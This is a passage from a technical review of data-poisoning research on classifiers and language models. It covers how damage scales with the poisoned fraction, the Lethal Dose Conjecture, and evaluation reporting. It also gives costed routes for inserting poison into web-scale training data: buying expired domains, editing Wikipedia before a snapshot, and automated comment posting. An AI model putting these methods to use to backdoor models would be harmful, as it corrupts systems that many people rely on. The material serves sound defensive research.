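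The upper bound proved by Steinhardt and colleagues goes further and rules out the number hypothesis for the learners it covers, because a fixed number of poisoned points cannot keep doing the same damage as the clean data grows. Poison can add at most *r* times the highest loss of any acceptable point, where *r* is the ratio of poisoned to clean points. If that highest loss is 5, then 100 poisoned points can add at most 0.05 to the loss with 10,000 clean points, and at most 0.0005 with a million.

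The same holds for test error under the mean rule, which rose by one percentage point when poison made up a tenth of the positive class. If the clean data grow a hundredfold and the number of poisoned points stays the same, their share falls to 0.11% and the increase in error shrinks to about 0.0001 percentage points.

For language models, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage directly. They corrupted a share of the pretraining tokens at random, at higher rates than backdoor studies use, and compared perplexity on clean text with that of a matched clean model. The relative increase was roughly

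increase = *C* · ε^*a*,

where *a* was not a whole number. Both *C* and *a* changed with model size and as training went on. So although the damage followed the fraction in each set of runs, a tester couldn't take the curve from one model and apply it to another.

Halder and colleagues prove that if training responds smoothly to poison and starts from the best clean model, the damage generally grows with ε², as it does for the mean rule. An exponent that isn't a whole number therefore needs another cause. They offer a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information and the learner caps the influence of any one example. Raising the cap preserves more clean information but lets in more poison. With the best cap, the exponent depends on how the data grow relative to the number of parameters. When *q*, which sets how common extreme examples are, is 4, the exponent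 is ⅔ if the data and parameters grow together and 1.5 if the data far outgrow the parameters. Diluting the poison a hundredfold then reduces the damage by a factor of about 22 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. They present the link between this model and real language models as a hypothesis. Their poison was random, so an optimised attack might scale differently.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

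Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, asked how much poison would defeat every possible defence on a given task. They conjectured that the answer depends on how much clean data the task needs. Let *m* be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can classify a given test input correctly with a chosen probability, and let *N* be the size of the training set. The conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than about

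*N*/*m* poisoned points,

up to a constant factor. The attacker knows how clean data are distributed and may both insert and remove points. With more poison than this, the attacker can reduce the chance of a correct answer to that of a random guess.

For example, suppose an image takes at least *m* = 500 clean examples to classify reliably. The lethal dose is on the order of 100 points with 50,000 training images and 10,000 points with 5 million, so the fraction stays at about 1/*m*, or 0.2%. An easier image that takes only 50 examples would have a lethal dose ten times as large. Intuitively, if one point in *m* is poisoned, a random sample just large enough to learn from will contain one poisoned point on average.

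Wang and colleagues prove this scaling in three settings. In the first, each class contains one kind of input, and the learner only has to learn which label goes with each kind. In the second, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorise them. In the third, the classes form round, bell-shaped clouds of equal width. All three proofs place conditions on the learner that rule out cases such as a learner that ignores its training data.

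They also give a more general argument. Suppose the test input has different correct labels in two possible worlds, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds assign to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell the worlds apart, while an attacker can make one look like the other by changing about δ*N* of the *N* training points. If δ is 1%, the learner needs at least 50 examples before its chance of picking a given world can be 50 percentage points higher when that world is the true one, and the attacker needs to change about 100 points in a training set of 10,000. This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it for every task.

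If the conjecture is true, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model needs as little data as possible to learn. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the models better data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images. The number of poisoned points the vote could provably withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a traffic-sign dataset, at similar accuracy.

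The conjecture concerns one test input at a time, so little about indiscriminate attacks follows from it. Suya and colleagues note that it may overestimate their effect, because an indiscriminate attacker has to use the same poisoned points against every test input.

The conjecture that the tolerable amount of poison grows with the training set can hold alongside the 2025 finding that it stays almost constant. The conjecture is about the best possible defence, while Souly and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way, and an ordinary learner may fail with far fewer poisoned points than the lethal dose. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Gao and others that a defence is possible whenever the poisoned share shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, as it does when 250 poisoned documents are placed in ever larger corpora. These results suggest that the near-constant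 number is a weakness of current training methods and not an unavoidable consequence of using more data. This conclusion is tentative because the theory covers classification and the experiments concern text generation.

### How much an attacker could control

Many older curves use poisoning fractions of 10% or 20%, which may be realistic for a spam filter with few users but aren't for a corpus collected from the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined ten popular datasets and described two attacks that would get malicious examples into them. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired addresses and change what they contain. Others are built from a snapshot of a site such as Wikipedia, so an attacker can edit pages just before the snapshot. In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

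The first method could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for around $60. For the second, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus of about three trillion tokens. That would be some 8 billion poisoned tokens, 19,000 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

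Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who posts comments on ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training data in three steps:

- About 3.4% of sampled pages had a comment section.
- When they simulated comments on these pages, 71.9% survived the extraction of text from the page.
- Of those, 5.5% survived the filters for format, language and quality.

These multiply to about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 comments in the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They posted nothing on real sites, where owners' defences might lower the true chance, and other developers' filters may differ.

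Even if 250 comments got through, they might not be enough. The comments averaged 37.5 words, compared with 1,680 tokens for the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiments, so 250 comments would contain only about 9,400 words. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

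For web-scale pretraining, the relevant part of the curve lies below about 0.3%, which could still mean anywhere from hundreds to millions of poisoned documents. Fine-tuning sets are smaller and often come from contractors, some of whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues note that there is much less research on how feasible this is.

### What to report

An evaluator should report *n*, *p* and ε for every point on a curve, and measure the curve for at least two sizes of training set. Three measurements are enough for a first check. The first uses an *n* and *p* at which the attack clearly works but its effect hasn't levelled off. The second multiplies *n* by 100 and keeps *p* the same, and the third multiplies both by 100. If the second result matches the first, the damage depends on the number of poisoned points. If the third matches the first and the second is much lower,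 the damage depends on the fraction.

The result may well fall in between, and a minimum poisoning budget describes this better. If an attack needs *p*₁ points in a training set of size *N*₁ and *p*₂ in a set of size *N*₂, the tester can calculate

*a* = ln(*p*₂/*p*₁)/ln(*N*₂/*N*₁).

If *a* is 0, the required number of poisoned points stays constant as the training set grows, and if *a* is 1, the required fraction does. At ½, a training set a hundred times larger requires ten times as many poisoned points. In the formula fitted to the GPT-3.5 results, *a* is about 0.03. Testing a third training-set size lets the tester see whether *a* is changing, which it should if clean examples of the trigger start to accumulate.

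The evaluator should keep the model, learning rate and batch size the same across training set sizes, or report how they changed, since each can alter the number of poisoned points required. For text, the evaluator should count tokens as well as documents.
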